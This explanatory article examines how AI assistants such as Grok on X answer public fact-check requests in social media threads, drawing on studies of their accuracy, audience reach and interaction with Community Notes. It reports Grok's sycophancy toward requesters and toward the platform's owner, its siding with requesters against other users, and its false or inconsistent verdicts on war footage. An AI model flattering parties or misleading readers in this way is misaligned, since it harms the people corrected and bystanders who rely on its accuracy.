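# How AI assistants should correct people in public social media threads

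## What happens when someone tags an assistant in a public thread?

A feed assistant is an AI assistant that posts replies in public threads on a social platform. The best known is xAI's Grok, which answers on X (formerly Twitter). A user writes "@grok" and a question in a post, and Grok's answer appears in the thread for anyone to read. People ask it to name a film, explain a joke or alter a photograph, and they often ask whether somebody else's post is true. When Grok answers that it isn't, it makes a public correction, which is a publicly visible reply that calls a post false or misleading.

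Most social platforms that added AI assistants put them in private chats, where only the person asking sees the answer. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, treats X as a distinct case because the assistant's answer becomes part of a conversation among people. One of those people wrote the post in question and usually didn't ask for a judgement on it.

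### One thread, step by step

In this invented example, Nadia posts on X that the Elm Street library in her town is closing for good on Friday, with no vote and no warning. The library does close on Friday, but only for six weeks, while builders repair the roof, and the town council announced this on its website a month earlier. Nadia saw a paper sign on the door and drew the wrong conclusion. Some neighbours reply angrily about the council, and a few repost her. Then Colin, who does not know Nadia, replies to her post: "@grok is this true?"

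Colin is the requester, the user who tags the assistant and asks it something. Nadia is the author, the person whose post Colin wants checked. Everyone else who reads the thread is a bystander.

Before Grok can answer, it needs to work out what "this" refers to. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 exchanges between August and November 2025 and distinguished up to four posts in each: the root that opens the conversation, the focal post to which the requester replies, the prompt that tags Grok, and Grok's reply. Nadia's post is both the root and the focal post because Colin replied to it directly. If he had replied to a neighbour's comment that the mayor had already sold the building, that comment would have been the focal post, and Grok would have needed Nadia's post as well to make sense of it.

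Like Colin, most people ask by replying within an existing thread. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8 percent of prompts came this way. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) gathered 47,899 requests for verification from January and February 2026. Of the questioned posts that were still online, about 84 percent were the first in their threads, as Nadia's is.

The model then receives the system prompt, followed by the posts from the thread, including Colin's question. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the operator (here xAI) gives the model. It can set the length and tone of replies, the sources to prefer and the requests to refuse. Neither Colin nor Nadia wrote the system prompt, and it does not appear in the thread, but changing one line of it can alter every reply Grok posts from then on.

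Grok can also search the web and current posts on X. Suppose it finds the council's notice and replies: "No. The library closes on Friday for six weeks of roof repairs and then reopens, according to the town council." The "no" is the verdict, the assistant's judgement that a claim is true, false or mixed. "Mixed" would also have been defensible, since the library does close on Friday, and Nadia would probably have preferred it. Wack and Warren recovered an answer from Grok for 24,439 questioned posts. Its verdict was true for 40.0 percent of them, false for 37.9 percent and mixed for 20.0 percent, and it declined to judge the remaining 2.1 percent.

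The invented reply is better sourced than most real ones because it names the council. Only 30.4 percent of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred only to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

The reply appears within seconds under Colin's request rather than directly under Nadia's post, so people who scroll past her post in a feed will not see it. Colin also seems able to remove the reply by deleting his request. When Mei and colleagues spot-checked Grok replies that had disappeared within 48 hours, most of the requests were gone too.

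Grok replied to about 62 percent of the posts that tagged it during Mei and colleagues' study, so Colin might instead have got no answer. His question would then have stayed in the thread on its own, showing readers that he doubted Nadia's post.

### What each party wants from the reply

Colin may just want to know whether the library is closing, or he may already suspect the answer and want Nadia's neighbours to see it. Mei and colleagues sorted the exchanges by the role Grok played in them, and two of the roles match these motives fairly well. As "Truth Arbiter", Grok decides a question that several users dispute, and as "Advocate", it gives one user material to use in an argument.

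It is hard to say how many requesters want to embarrass someone. Wack and Warren used the language model Claude to sort the requests in their study, and it classed 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. In their own spot-checks, they found users who tagged Grok to mock a poster. Bobek and colleagues, who looked at all kinds of prompts and not only requests for verification, classed 9.9 percent as humour and 0.4 percent as harassment, with "Define woke for this idiot" as one example. The categories differ too much for a direct comparison. A bare "is this true?" is also hard to classify, because a curious person and a hostile one can type the same words.

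Nadia wants people to care about the library. If she has made a mistake, she probably wants to know, but she would rather not find out from an AI assistant, at a stranger's request, in front of people she will meet at the shops. The best reply for her makes it easy to say "thanks, I misread the sign" and carry on.

The bystanders want to know whether to return their books by Friday or write to the council, though some are there for the argument. They do not seem to expect Grok to side with the doubter automatically. In September 2026, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 US adults how often Grok judges the claims it checks to be true, and the median answer was in the 45 to 54 percent band.

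The assistant has no stake in the library, but its training has left it with a tendency towards sycophancy, which means saying what pleases someone instead of what is accurate. In a private chat the obvious person to please is the user, but in Nadia's thread it could be Colin, who asked; Nadia, whose post is under discussion; the angry neighbours; or the company that runs the assistant. If Colin had written "@grok explain why she's lying", a sycophantic reply would have accepted the accusation and left out the part of Nadia's post that was correct. Sycophancy towards an owner has also happened in practice. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* lists sycophantic praise for Elon Musk, who controls X, among Grok's best-known failures.

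The platform's owner wants people to use the platform, and increasingly to use its AI products. Gies Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025) gives engagement as the main purpose of Grok on X and of an earlier bot on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), Weibo users engaged more with posts that had received a bot comment, although the bot did not lead people to post more overall. An owner with this aim has no particular reason to prefer a reply that settles the library question over one that keeps the argument going, but does have a reason to avoid replies so wrong or cruel that they make the news.

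### The other correction system on X

Nadia's post could also attract a Community Note. On X, a contributor can write a short note with links and mark the post either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors then rate the note. A scoring algorithm uses each rater's past ratings to estimate where that rater tends to stand, and X shows the note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The note then appears directly beneath the post for everyone who sees the post.

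X shows readers only notes that mark a post "potentially misleading". Contributors can also write notes saying that a post is accurate, but only other raters see them. Wack and Warren trace the rule to March 2022, when X stopped giving statuses to notes that called a post accurate because raters often marked them unhelpful, saying the post didn't need a note. X resumed the ratings later that year, but these notes still couldn't get the status "Helpful", which a note needs to be displayed. According to its documentation, X plans to change this.

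Suppose instead that the library really is closing for good and Colin is wrong to doubt it. Grok can tell him that Nadia is right, but the rule prevents X from showing a Community Note that says so. Such cases are not rare. Where Grok gave a plain true or false verdict, it judged 51.4 percent of the questioned posts to be true. Some of those verdicts will be wrong, but contributors evidently saw a need too, since they wrote 2,981 notes vouching for questioned posts, none of which X could show.

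The two systems seldom cover the same post. Of the 29,294 questioned posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4 percent had no note of any kind and 3.3 percent had a note displayed. For most people in Nadia's position, therefore, the assistant's reply is the only correction that either system provides.

### From Grok to other platforms

Bobek and colleagues date Grok's integration into X to March 7, 2025, the day their sample of its public replies begins. Mei and colleagues record that xAI opened tagging to all users in early August 2025, with tighter limits for those who did not pay, but it did not publish the limits. Users were soon making millions of requests a week. Wack and Warren note that by October 2026, only subscribers to X Premium, the paid tier, got an answer at times of high demand. This restriction was not in force when they collected their data at the start of the year.

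Users on X could tag AskPerplexity, an account run by the AI search company Perplexity, in the same way as Grok. Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to the two assistants between February and September 2025.

Both accounts answer when a user calls them. Other assistants comment unasked, so the platform's owner alone decides whose posts receive a reply. Weibo's CommentRobot began doing this in December 2023. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) describes how the bot scans posts for their meaning and mood and responds to match, congratulating users on good news or complimenting a selfie. Many users found it disturbing, particularly when it produced nonsense, and someone set up an account called "Victims of Robot" to collect its inappropriate comments. The problem was tactlessness more than factual error,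 even though the bot was mostly meant to be nice, and users would find an unrequested correction harder to accept.

The two kinds overlap, because Weibo users also tag CommentRobot. *A Large-Scale Dataset of Interactions Between Weibo Users and Platform-Empowered LLM Agent* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contains 557,645 such interactions from 304,400 users over 17 months.

Meta AI on Threads, Meta's text-based social app, also does both. Meta announced a test of "@meta.ai" mentions in posts and replies in a May 12, 2026 update to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). The test began in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Social Media Today reports that only users with public accounts can tag the assistant, that its answers are text-only and that anyone in the app can view them. The account also publishes its own posts, as The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for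 all users worldwide* (2026) notes, and users can mute it but not block it. According to Engadget, users can hide the assistant's replies under their own posts, so Nadia could have hidden the correction on Threads.

By late July, Meta was still testing the public replies, while rolling out private chats with the assistant to Threads users worldwide. According to Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* (2026), Meta said it did this because users wanted context on posts without having to share their conversations publicly. It seems that some people who might have tagged the assistant publicly would rather ask in private.

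In China, Tencent brought its assistant Yuanbao into WeChat's comment sections in 2025, under articles from public accounts and videos on the Channels service. According to Tencent's description, reported by the news agency 經濟通, Yuanbao is meant to explain the article or video, including any memes, and answer follow-up questions without sounding preachy or perfunctory. This makes it more of a reading companion than a fact-checker, though readers can presumably ask it whether an article is right. People were still tagging it in mid-2026. *微信居然藏了这么多免费AI功能,不用都对不起这内存* (2026), 每日新闻摘录's guide to WeChat's AI features, describes users asking Yuanbao to summarize long articles or lighten the mood with jokes. Its standing within Tencent looks weaker. In December, the technology commentator 竞合人工智能 asked in *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (2026) why Yuanbao had lost the company's internal AI race, and observed that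 marketing can win a product a hundred million users without bringing them back every day.

| Assistant | How it enters a thread | Latest dated account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | A user tags it | October 2026: in service, but for paying subscribers only at busy times | Wack and Warren |
| AskPerplexity on X | A user tags it | September 2025: end of the count of requests; present state unclear | Wack and Warren |
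| Meta AI on Threads | A user tags it; it also publishes its own posts | July 2026: public replies still a test, launched in five countries | Engadget |
| CommentRobot on Weibo | It comments unasked; users also tag it | November 2025: publication of data on its use; present state unclear | Gu and colleagues |
| Yuanbao on WeChat | A user tags it | June 2026: users still tagging it | 每日新闻摘录 |

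## How does correcting someone in a thread differ from correcting them in a private chat?

Nadia could have learned about the roof repairs in private. If she had asked an assistant to help her write a letter against the closure, it would probably have looked up the library, found the council's notice and told her that the building reopens after six weeks. Colin got the same correction in the thread. In a private chat, Nadia would have been both the person asking and the person who was mistaken, and nobody else would have known about her mistake.

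Colin could also have asked privately. Mei and colleagues mention a button on X posts that opens a chat with Grok on the user's own screen. Сизов (2026) reports in *Користувачі Threads тепер можуть спілкуватися з Meta AI у своїх особистих повідомленнях* that Threads users can now send a post to Meta AI in a direct message and ask about it there. Someone who tags the assistant in the thread has either decided against asking privately, where the post's author would not have seen the question, or not noticed that they could.

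### What people use Grok for in public

Mei and colleagues sampled 500 of Grok's English replies a day from August 15 to November 17, 2025, and traced each one back to the posts above it. Two of the researchers read 1,002 of these exchanges in their full threads and listed ten roles Grok plays. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then assigned one role to each of the 41,735 exchanges. On 99 test cases, it agreed with the human coders fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

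The most common role was "Oracle", at 34.6 percent, in which Grok supplies information such as the name of a song. "Advocate" made up 19.4 percent, "Adversary" 12.2 percent and "Truth Arbiter" 11.2 percent. In an Adversary exchange, a user argues with Grok because it has taken the other side. The boundary between Oracle and Advocate is unclear, since the human coders often disagreed about whether a user wanted information or support in an argument.

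The Advocate, Adversary and Truth Arbiter roles all involve disputed claims and together account for 42.8 percent of the exchanges. Such uses are much rarer in studies of private chats, where people mostly want help with writing, learning or finding things out. Advice is one of the main uses of private assistants, but Grok was an "Advisor" in only 0.6 percent of the exchanges. That figure may be too low, because when the same team sorted the exchanges by use and allowed several labels for each, 12.8 percent included a request for advice or an opinion.

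Bobek and colleagues studied an earlier period, March 7 to May 28, 2025, and included all languages. Their 169,137 prompt-reply pairs concerned 69,157 posts. They used another Google model, Gemma 3, to assign each prompt one intent. It classed 36.6 percent as requests for information, 17.8 percent as verification, 12.5 percent as debate and 4.4 percent as requests to explain, summarise or translate something in the thread.

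Estimates of how common fact-checking is vary widely. Mei and colleagues put it at 21.7 percent of exchanges, while Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, put it at 7.6 percent of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X. The studies probably defined fact-checking differently, but in all of them most people who tag Grok want something other than a fact-check.

The corrections come late in a thread, but usually before a Community Note. Bobek and colleagues found that people asked for verification a median of 6.03 hours after the post went up. Grok's median response time across all kinds of request was 2.68 minutes. Where contributors wrote a Community Note, the first one took a median of 10 hours, and the first one that X displayed took a median of 21 hours. Of the posts that eventually got a displayed note, 85.7 percent had prompted someone to ask Grok a question before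 the note appeared.

Few posts got both. Of the 69,157 posts, 11.2 percent drew a request for a note, 4.9 percent drew a note and 0.9 percent had one displayed. Wack and Warren later reported higher figures, but they looked only at requests for verification. Among posts that users asked Grok to verify, Bobek and colleagues' figures also rise, to 9.98 percent with a note written and 2.23 percent with one displayed. How often people tagged Grok under a post did not predict whether X would display a note on it. Two of the team's robustness checks show a slight association between tagging and contributors writing a note, so the two systems may not be entirely separate.

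In the third study, *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) examined how other users receive Grok's posts. They collected 182,707 threads (1,098,394 posts) from March to early October 2025. They left out each thread's root post, which usually gets far more attention than the posts below it, and compared Grok's posts with those of the human participants.

| Average per post | Human posts | Grok's posts |
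|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Threads vary widely in popularity, so Migliarini and colleagues also compared posts within the same thread. They estimated that Grok's posts got 8.3 percent fewer likes and 37.5 percent fewer replies than other posts. They conclude that Grok's posts discourage discussion and that users treat Grok as a low-status utility, consulting it and arguing with it but seldom showing approval.

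The difference in likes is real but tiny for most posts. In a random pair of one human post and one Grok post, the human post has more likes only 0.6 percentage points more often than the Grok post does. The difference in replies may partly come from how the team built its threads. They started from a reply by Grok and worked upwards, from each post to the one it answered. Every human post they reached this way therefore had at least one reply, while Grok's final post could have none. A sample that also followed the threads downwards would be needed to show whether Grok ends conversations.

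### How many people see a correction?

Grok replies in widely viewed threads, but most of its replies seem to reach only a small part of the audience. In Mei and colleagues' sample, the root posts had a median of 39,304 views, while the median Grok reply had 20 after 48 hours. Some replies were viewed far more often, which raised the mean to 147. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views per reply in a sample that covered different months and included all languages.

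A few widely seen replies can raise the mean far above the median. If 999 replies had 20 views each and one had 127,020, the median would be 20 and the mean 147, the same as in the study. The real distribution is smoother, but with any distribution that has this median and mean, the less-seen half of the replies had at most 20 views each. They therefore contributed at most 10 to the mean of 147, or about 7 percent of all views.

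The typical post that someone questions has probably had far fewer views than the median of 39,304 for root posts. The researchers sampled replies by Grok and then looked up their threads, so threads with many Grok replies were much more likely to be included. Grok was posting about 204,000 English replies a day and the team took 500 of them, or roughly one in 400. A thread with a single Grok reply therefore had about a 0.25 percent chance of being included, while one with 300 Grok replies on the same day had about an even chance. Posts with millions of views attract hundreds of people who tag Grok, but a post like Nadia's might attract one.

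Even in a busy thread, most readers never reach Grok's reply, which sits under the requester's comment. Half of the requesters had 184 followers or fewer, and the median request came 7.8 hours after the root post, when most people had probably stopped reading the thread.

Differences in sampling also help explain why Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes in Migliarini and colleagues' data and only 0.78 in Mei and colleagues'. Migliarini and colleagues collected whole conversations, so many of the posts in their average came from long threads, and they acknowledge that their method may favour busy or controversial topics. They may also have counted likes longer after posting. Their averages are useful for comparing Grok with people in the same threads, but they are a poor guide to how an ordinary reply is received.

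Replies that each have a small audience can still get many views in total. Grok posted about 13,000 replies an hour across all languages during Mei and colleagues' study. If replies in other languages were viewed as often as the English ones, one day's replies would get about 46 million views within 48 hours.

Claims about the audience for these corrections therefore need to specify whose experience they describe. The median number of views is the better guide for a person whose post Grok has corrected, and it suggests a couple of dozen views, some of them by that person and the requester. Total views matter more for claims about Grok's influence on public opinion, and a small share of the replies may account for most of them. Neither number shows who the viewers are, which might matter to Nadia if they were twenty neighbours rather than twenty strangers.

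The counts also leave out screenshots, which can spread a reply well beyond its thread, and they all date from 2025. Moon (2026) reports in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X has since changed its ranking to favour replies from people the reader already follows. This could push Grok's replies further down for people who don't follow its account, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

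### Whom does the assistant have reason to please?

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like being agreed with. This discourages correction in a private chat, because the person who is wrong is usually also the person whose approval the assistant has been trained to win. If Nadia asks for help with an angry letter, she may be less pleased if the assistant mentions the roof than if it just drafts the letter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) raises the question of whether commercial pressure could make this worse, since companies may supply more flattery if users want it.

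In the thread, Colin suspects that Nadia is wrong and Nadia believes that she is right, so no verdict can please them both. That might make an accurate answer easier to give, but the assistant could still be pushed to please one side. If its operator trained it on requesters' reactions, it would learn to favour people who doubt other people's posts, and if the operator trained it on likes, it would learn to favour whichever side had more supporters in the thread.

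Requesters can also get the answer they want by choosing the question. Mei and colleagues describe a user who asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together" and then asked how it applied to the people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Grok could answer both questions accurately and still help build the user's case. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that this sort of help matters more than compliments. In its experiment, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning best predicted the effect on people's choices, followed by open agreement and then flattery.

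Some people who tag Grok are performing for other readers. Another user in Mei and colleagues' sample kept asking Grok for ten more names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, and used the growing list in an argument. Others brought Grok in as a guest expert. In Bobek and colleagues' data, people who tagged Grok more than once used it for debate more often than people who tagged it once (18.6 versus 10.3 percent).

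Many of these performances have almost no audience, judging by the view counts. But requesters can't know that when they post, and they can look for a bigger audience afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Grok is an epistemic weapon* points out that users can like and repost Grok's replies in the same way as any other post. They can also quote an old reply in a new dispute. Anyone who reads the thread can take a screenshot of Nadia's correction, whereas a screenshot of a private chat normally gets out only if the person who had the conversation shares it.

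People may have more sympathetic reasons for tagging Grok, such as avoiding the abuse that often follows when they correct strangers online. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 corrections to see whether people respond differently when Grok does the correcting. Colin may also have thought that tagging Grok would be less rude than telling Nadia himself.

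#### Does Grok give in less in public?

Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy from Grok in their sample, and they contrast it with many other chatbots. Grok frequently defended its answers with phrases like "I stand by the facts". When it found it had made a mistake, such as relying on a biased source, it apologised and changed its position. This is the behaviour one would hope to see if an audience made an assistant less likely to give in to pressure.

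The remark is weak evidence that a public setting makes Grok more stubborn, however. It is an impression from reading exchanges, not a measured rate, and the study had no private chats with the same model for comparison. Grok might have been just as stubborn in private because of its training or its system prompt.

Some of the firmness may even have been sycophancy towards someone else. Mei and colleagues note that Adversary exchanges can arise when Grok sides with one user and the others turn on it. Suppose Colin had written "@grok explain why she's lying" and Grok had done so. If Nadia then protested and Grok stood by its answer, Grok would seem to be resisting pressure, although it had given in to Colin at the start. Sycophancy towards the requester is also easier to overlook when nobody objects to the answer.

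The team defined sycophancy as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some other ways researchers have used the word, including taking the user's side in a personal conflict and failing to question how the user frames a situation. Those two are likely to matter most to the author of a questioned post. Mei and colleagues report that users sometimes asked Grok to reproach another user for hate speech or other toxic behaviour, and that Grok typically did. The targets may well have deserved it, but the finding shows that Grok will take a requester's side against someone else in the thread.

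Firmness also depends on the subject. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model by putting both sides of a question to it, 20 times each, in the manner of a casual friend. The model agreed with cat lovers in 100 percent of its answers and with dog lovers in 95 percent. On the shape of the earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. On a claim about sugar, it agreed with one side 90 percent of the time and with the opposite side 73.7 percent. A model can thus be firm on settled facts and still agree with both sides on less settled matters, which are the subject of many disputes on X.

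An example from Migliarini and colleagues shows both tendencies in one conversation. A user complained that X was restricting their posts while letting a more famous account off. Grok repeatedly sympathised with the user's frustration and agreed that moderation was inconsistent, but rejected the theory that this was deliberate, calling it "a messy system, not a conspiracy".

An assistant may also be too gentle with the author in a thread. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes "false balance toward absent parties", in which a model hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. In a thread, those people can read the reply and answer it, so a model could be more likely to hedge. If Nadia's post had been wrong in every detail, calling it "mixed" might have spared everyone some embarrassment, but it would have misled the neighbours.

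Mei and colleagues' observation therefore supports only the conclusion that, in late 2025, Grok did not readily drop a factual answer when someone argued with it. How often its first answer favoured the requester remains unknown.

### What changes for the person corrected

Nadia starts a private chat herself and can end it, whereas a stranger starts the conversation in the thread. She has to expect disagreement when she posts in public, but posting is a weaker form of consent than asking the assistant a question. At most, she gets some control after the assistant replies, as on Threads, where authors can hide Meta AI's replies.

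The assistant also has less information in a thread. In private it could ask Nadia what the sign on the door said before correcting her. In the thread it has only Colin's four words and whatever posts it can see. Mei and colleagues had the same problem when they used a model to sort requests by type. The model put many vague requests under "Other", although the researchers could tell what the user wanted after reading the whole thread on X.

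Nadia can dispute the correction in either setting, but doing so is harder in the thread. She can tag Grok and explain that she has spoken to the librarian, and users did sometimes get Grok to look up newer information this way. However, Grok leaves many requests unanswered. At busy times, if Colin subscribes to X Premium and Nadia doesn't, Grok may answer his request but not hers. Her objection would also sit below the correction, where even fewer people would read it.

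Mistakes harm different people in the two settings. If a private assistant wrongly told Nadia that the library was reopening, she would miss the chance to protest, and anyone she passed the error on to could suffer too. If Grok told Colin the same thing in the thread, Nadia would look foolish even though she was right, her neighbours might drop a justified campaign, and Colin would lose very little. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists false statements by Grok on US strikes against Iran, the Bondi Beach attack and Alex Pretti's killing. X's own head of product has corrected Grok in public, Mantzarlis notes, but most people who post have nobody of that standing to do it for them.

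| | Private chat | Public thread |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | The person corrected usually started the conversation | The author posted publicly but did not ask for a verdict; on Threads, authors can hide the reply afterwards (Сизов) |
| **Context** | The assistant can ask questions and draw on earlier messages | The assistant has a short request and the posts it can see, and usually answers at once |
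| **Permanence** | The exchange stays private unless the user shares it | On X, the reply usually seems to disappear if the requester deletes the request (Mei and colleagues); screenshots and quotations can outlast it |
| **Who can answer back** | The person corrected, immediately and without an audience | Anyone who can reply in the thread, but the assistant may not respond and few readers may see the objection |
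| **Who bears the cost of an error** | Mostly the user who relies on the answer | Mostly the author and the bystanders, while the requester may lose little |

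## How accurate are public verdicts, and do they change what the audience believes?

A wrong verdict in a thread can embarrass an author who was right and mislead other readers. Researchers can't easily measure how often verdicts are wrong, because they would first have to establish the truth about thousands of disputed posts. Instead, they have compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, Community Notes contributors and other AI models.

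### Agreement with fact-checkers

The February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, compares Grok and Perplexity with human fact-checkers on 100 posts from X. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other only 64.0 percent of the time.

A newer version, from September 2026, has a different title, two more authors and a larger sample. Wack and Warren report that in this version, three hired professionals rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain, and Grok matched their ratings almost as well as they matched each other's.

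| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests counted | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts rated by fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

The gap was statistically significant in the earlier version and has nearly closed in the newer one. Grok's figure rose by only 3.4 points, while the fact-checkers' agreement with each other fell by 4.7. The gap therefore narrowed more because the fact-checkers agreed less than because Grok's verdicts improved.

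Grok was not necessarily wrong about the other 42.1 percent. One professional might rate Nadia's post "false" because the library will reopen, and another might choose "uncertain" because it does close on Friday. The comparison counts those two ratings as a disagreement, just as it would count "true" and "false".

On posts that both assistants had rated, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. In the remaining 33.8 percent, one of them must have given an undecided rating. Most of their disagreements were therefore mild, but a requester who disliked one assistant's answer had a fair chance of getting a different one from the other.

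Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports from the same team's work that the assistants called true between 21 and 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Some of these verdicts will be plain errors, but others may concern posts that had their facts right and were misleadingly framed. Wack and Warren used Claude to sort 171 notes that X had displayed on posts Grok judged true. Of these notes, 57.3 percent said that the post's central claim was false, directly contradicting Grok. Another 37.4 percent objected to framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail without disputing the central claim.

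#### Whose posts do people question?

Posts by Republicans were about twice as likely as posts by Democrats to attract a fact-checking request, according to Rand's summary of the paper. Users from both parties questioned Republicans' posts more often. Republicans were 59 percent more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were 16 percent more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity.

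Both assistants also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. Grok's users lean Republican, so one would expect the opposite if it simply told them what they wanted to hear. Earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters. The assistants' ratings mean that Republicans receive more than their share of public corrections, but they do not show how accurate each party's posts are overall, because people choose which posts to question.

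### A thousand "false" verdicts

Wack and Warren instead checked Grok against another model. They drew 600 records, 200 for each of Grok's verdicts of true, false and mixed, and asked Perplexity's search model whether each post's central claim was accurate, without showing it Grok's answer.

Of the 200 posts that Grok had rated false, Perplexity rated 142 inaccurate and 36 accurate, and could not resolve the other 22. Excluding the unresolved posts, the two agreed on 142 of 178, or 79.8 percent. Agreement was slightly higher for Grok's "true" verdicts, at 149 of 177, or 84.2 percent.

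At that rate, Perplexity would agree with 798 out of 1,000 "false" verdicts on posts it could resolve and disagree with 202. Out of 1,000 "false" verdicts on all posts, the sample suggests that it would agree with 710, disagree with 180 and be unable to resolve 110.

If a post's central claim is either accurate or inaccurate, Grok and Perplexity disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Some of the 202 disagreements will therefore be Perplexity's mistakes rather than Grok's, and any posts that both models got wrong are among the 798 agreements.

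The number of errors can be worked out only by assuming something about Perplexity. Let *g* be the share of Grok's "false" verdicts that are wrong. Let *a* be the share of those wrong verdicts on which Perplexity gets the right answer, and *b* the share of Grok's correct verdicts on which Perplexity gets the wrong one. Then

*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b* = 0.202, so *g* = (0.202 − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

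The values of *a* and *b* below are invented, but none of them conflicts with the observed rate of agreement.

| When Grok is wrong, Perplexity is right (*a*) | When Grok is right, Perplexity is wrong (*b*) | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 202 |
| 90% | 10% | about 128 |
| 80% | 20% | about 3 |
| 50% | 10% | 255 |

In the last row, Perplexity repeats half of Grok's mistakes, as it might if both models had found the same unreliable web pages. The agreement rate then makes Grok look more accurate than it is. Wack and Warren give the same warning about errors in the same direction.

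The two models also had slightly different tasks. Grok was answering a user who had typed something like "is this true?", whereas Perplexity had instructions to judge only the central claim and ignore loose wording or missing context. For Nadia's post, Perplexity's answer could depend on whether it took the central claim to be that the library was closing or that it was closing for good. If a post had a picture or video, Perplexity received only the information that one was attached. The sample included only requests that Claude had classed as sincere, which excluded the mocking ones.

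Grok's "mixed" verdicts may matter more to people like Nadia. Perplexity could resolve 167 of the 200, and it found the central claim accurate in 100 of those. Many authors who publicly received a "mixed" verdict had apparently got the main point right.

The finding that 51.4 percent of questioned posts are true is more reliable than any single verdict, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. When Wack and Warren counted each request separately, Grok labelled 46.9 percent of the posts true. Treating Perplexity's labels as correct changed this figure to 50.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 46.3 to 54.3.

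None of this helps a bystander decide whether to believe a single reply. They could check the source, but fewer than a third of the answers gave one.

### Breaking news

Accuracy varies widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Grok is least accurate on images and video from events that are still unfolding, when there is little reliable reporting to compare them with.

For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation, collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the war, June 12 to 15, 2025. Nearly 130,000 were about the conflict, and almost half of those concerned misinformation or verification.

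One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport reached more than 6.8 million views. The man who uploaded it insisted that it was real and tagged Grok to prove it. Grok called the video "likely fabricated", but other users kept asking. They tagged Grok 353 times, and it answered 312 times.

Grok's answers were inconsistent, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31 percent said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and 34 percent said it showed damage at that airport or another one. In some replies, Grok said that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

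If each reply had a 31 percent chance of giving a false confirmation, two bystanders who each read one randomly chosen reply would have seen different answers on this point about 43 percent of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). An error rate measured on one answer per post would miss this disagreement. In Wack and Warren's sample, 233 of the 19,042 posts with a true or false verdict had received both. At most 4,530 of those posts had two or more such verdicts, so conflicts affected at least 5 percent of the posts where one could have shown up. The sample included only a tenth of the matching requests, so it may have missed other conflicts.

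Grok sometimes made mistakes even when it used good sources. It told users that another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, appeared to be real, and relied on current reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but they covered the war, not the video. A fake that fits the real news is harder to catch by searching, because the search returns many reports that support the surrounding story.

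Grok handled a written rumour from the same days much better. According to one post, Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, had secretly been working for Israel and had found safety there. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about it, and all of them said Grok could not verify the claim.

Grok's results were similarly uneven during the next year's war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Grok missing some fakes and correctly citing fact-checkers on others. Mantzarlis advises against trusting Grok on a single question about fast-moving news or images of conflict, but says its assessments may be right more often than wrong across many posts.

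An assistant can have a respectable average accuracy and still do badly at judging whether images and videos are authentic. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5 percent of the answered requests were about authenticity, while 89.8 percent were about whether a stated claim was true. A good average would do little to reassure users during a war, when many people are asking about the same few videos.

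### Did the audits test the same Grok?

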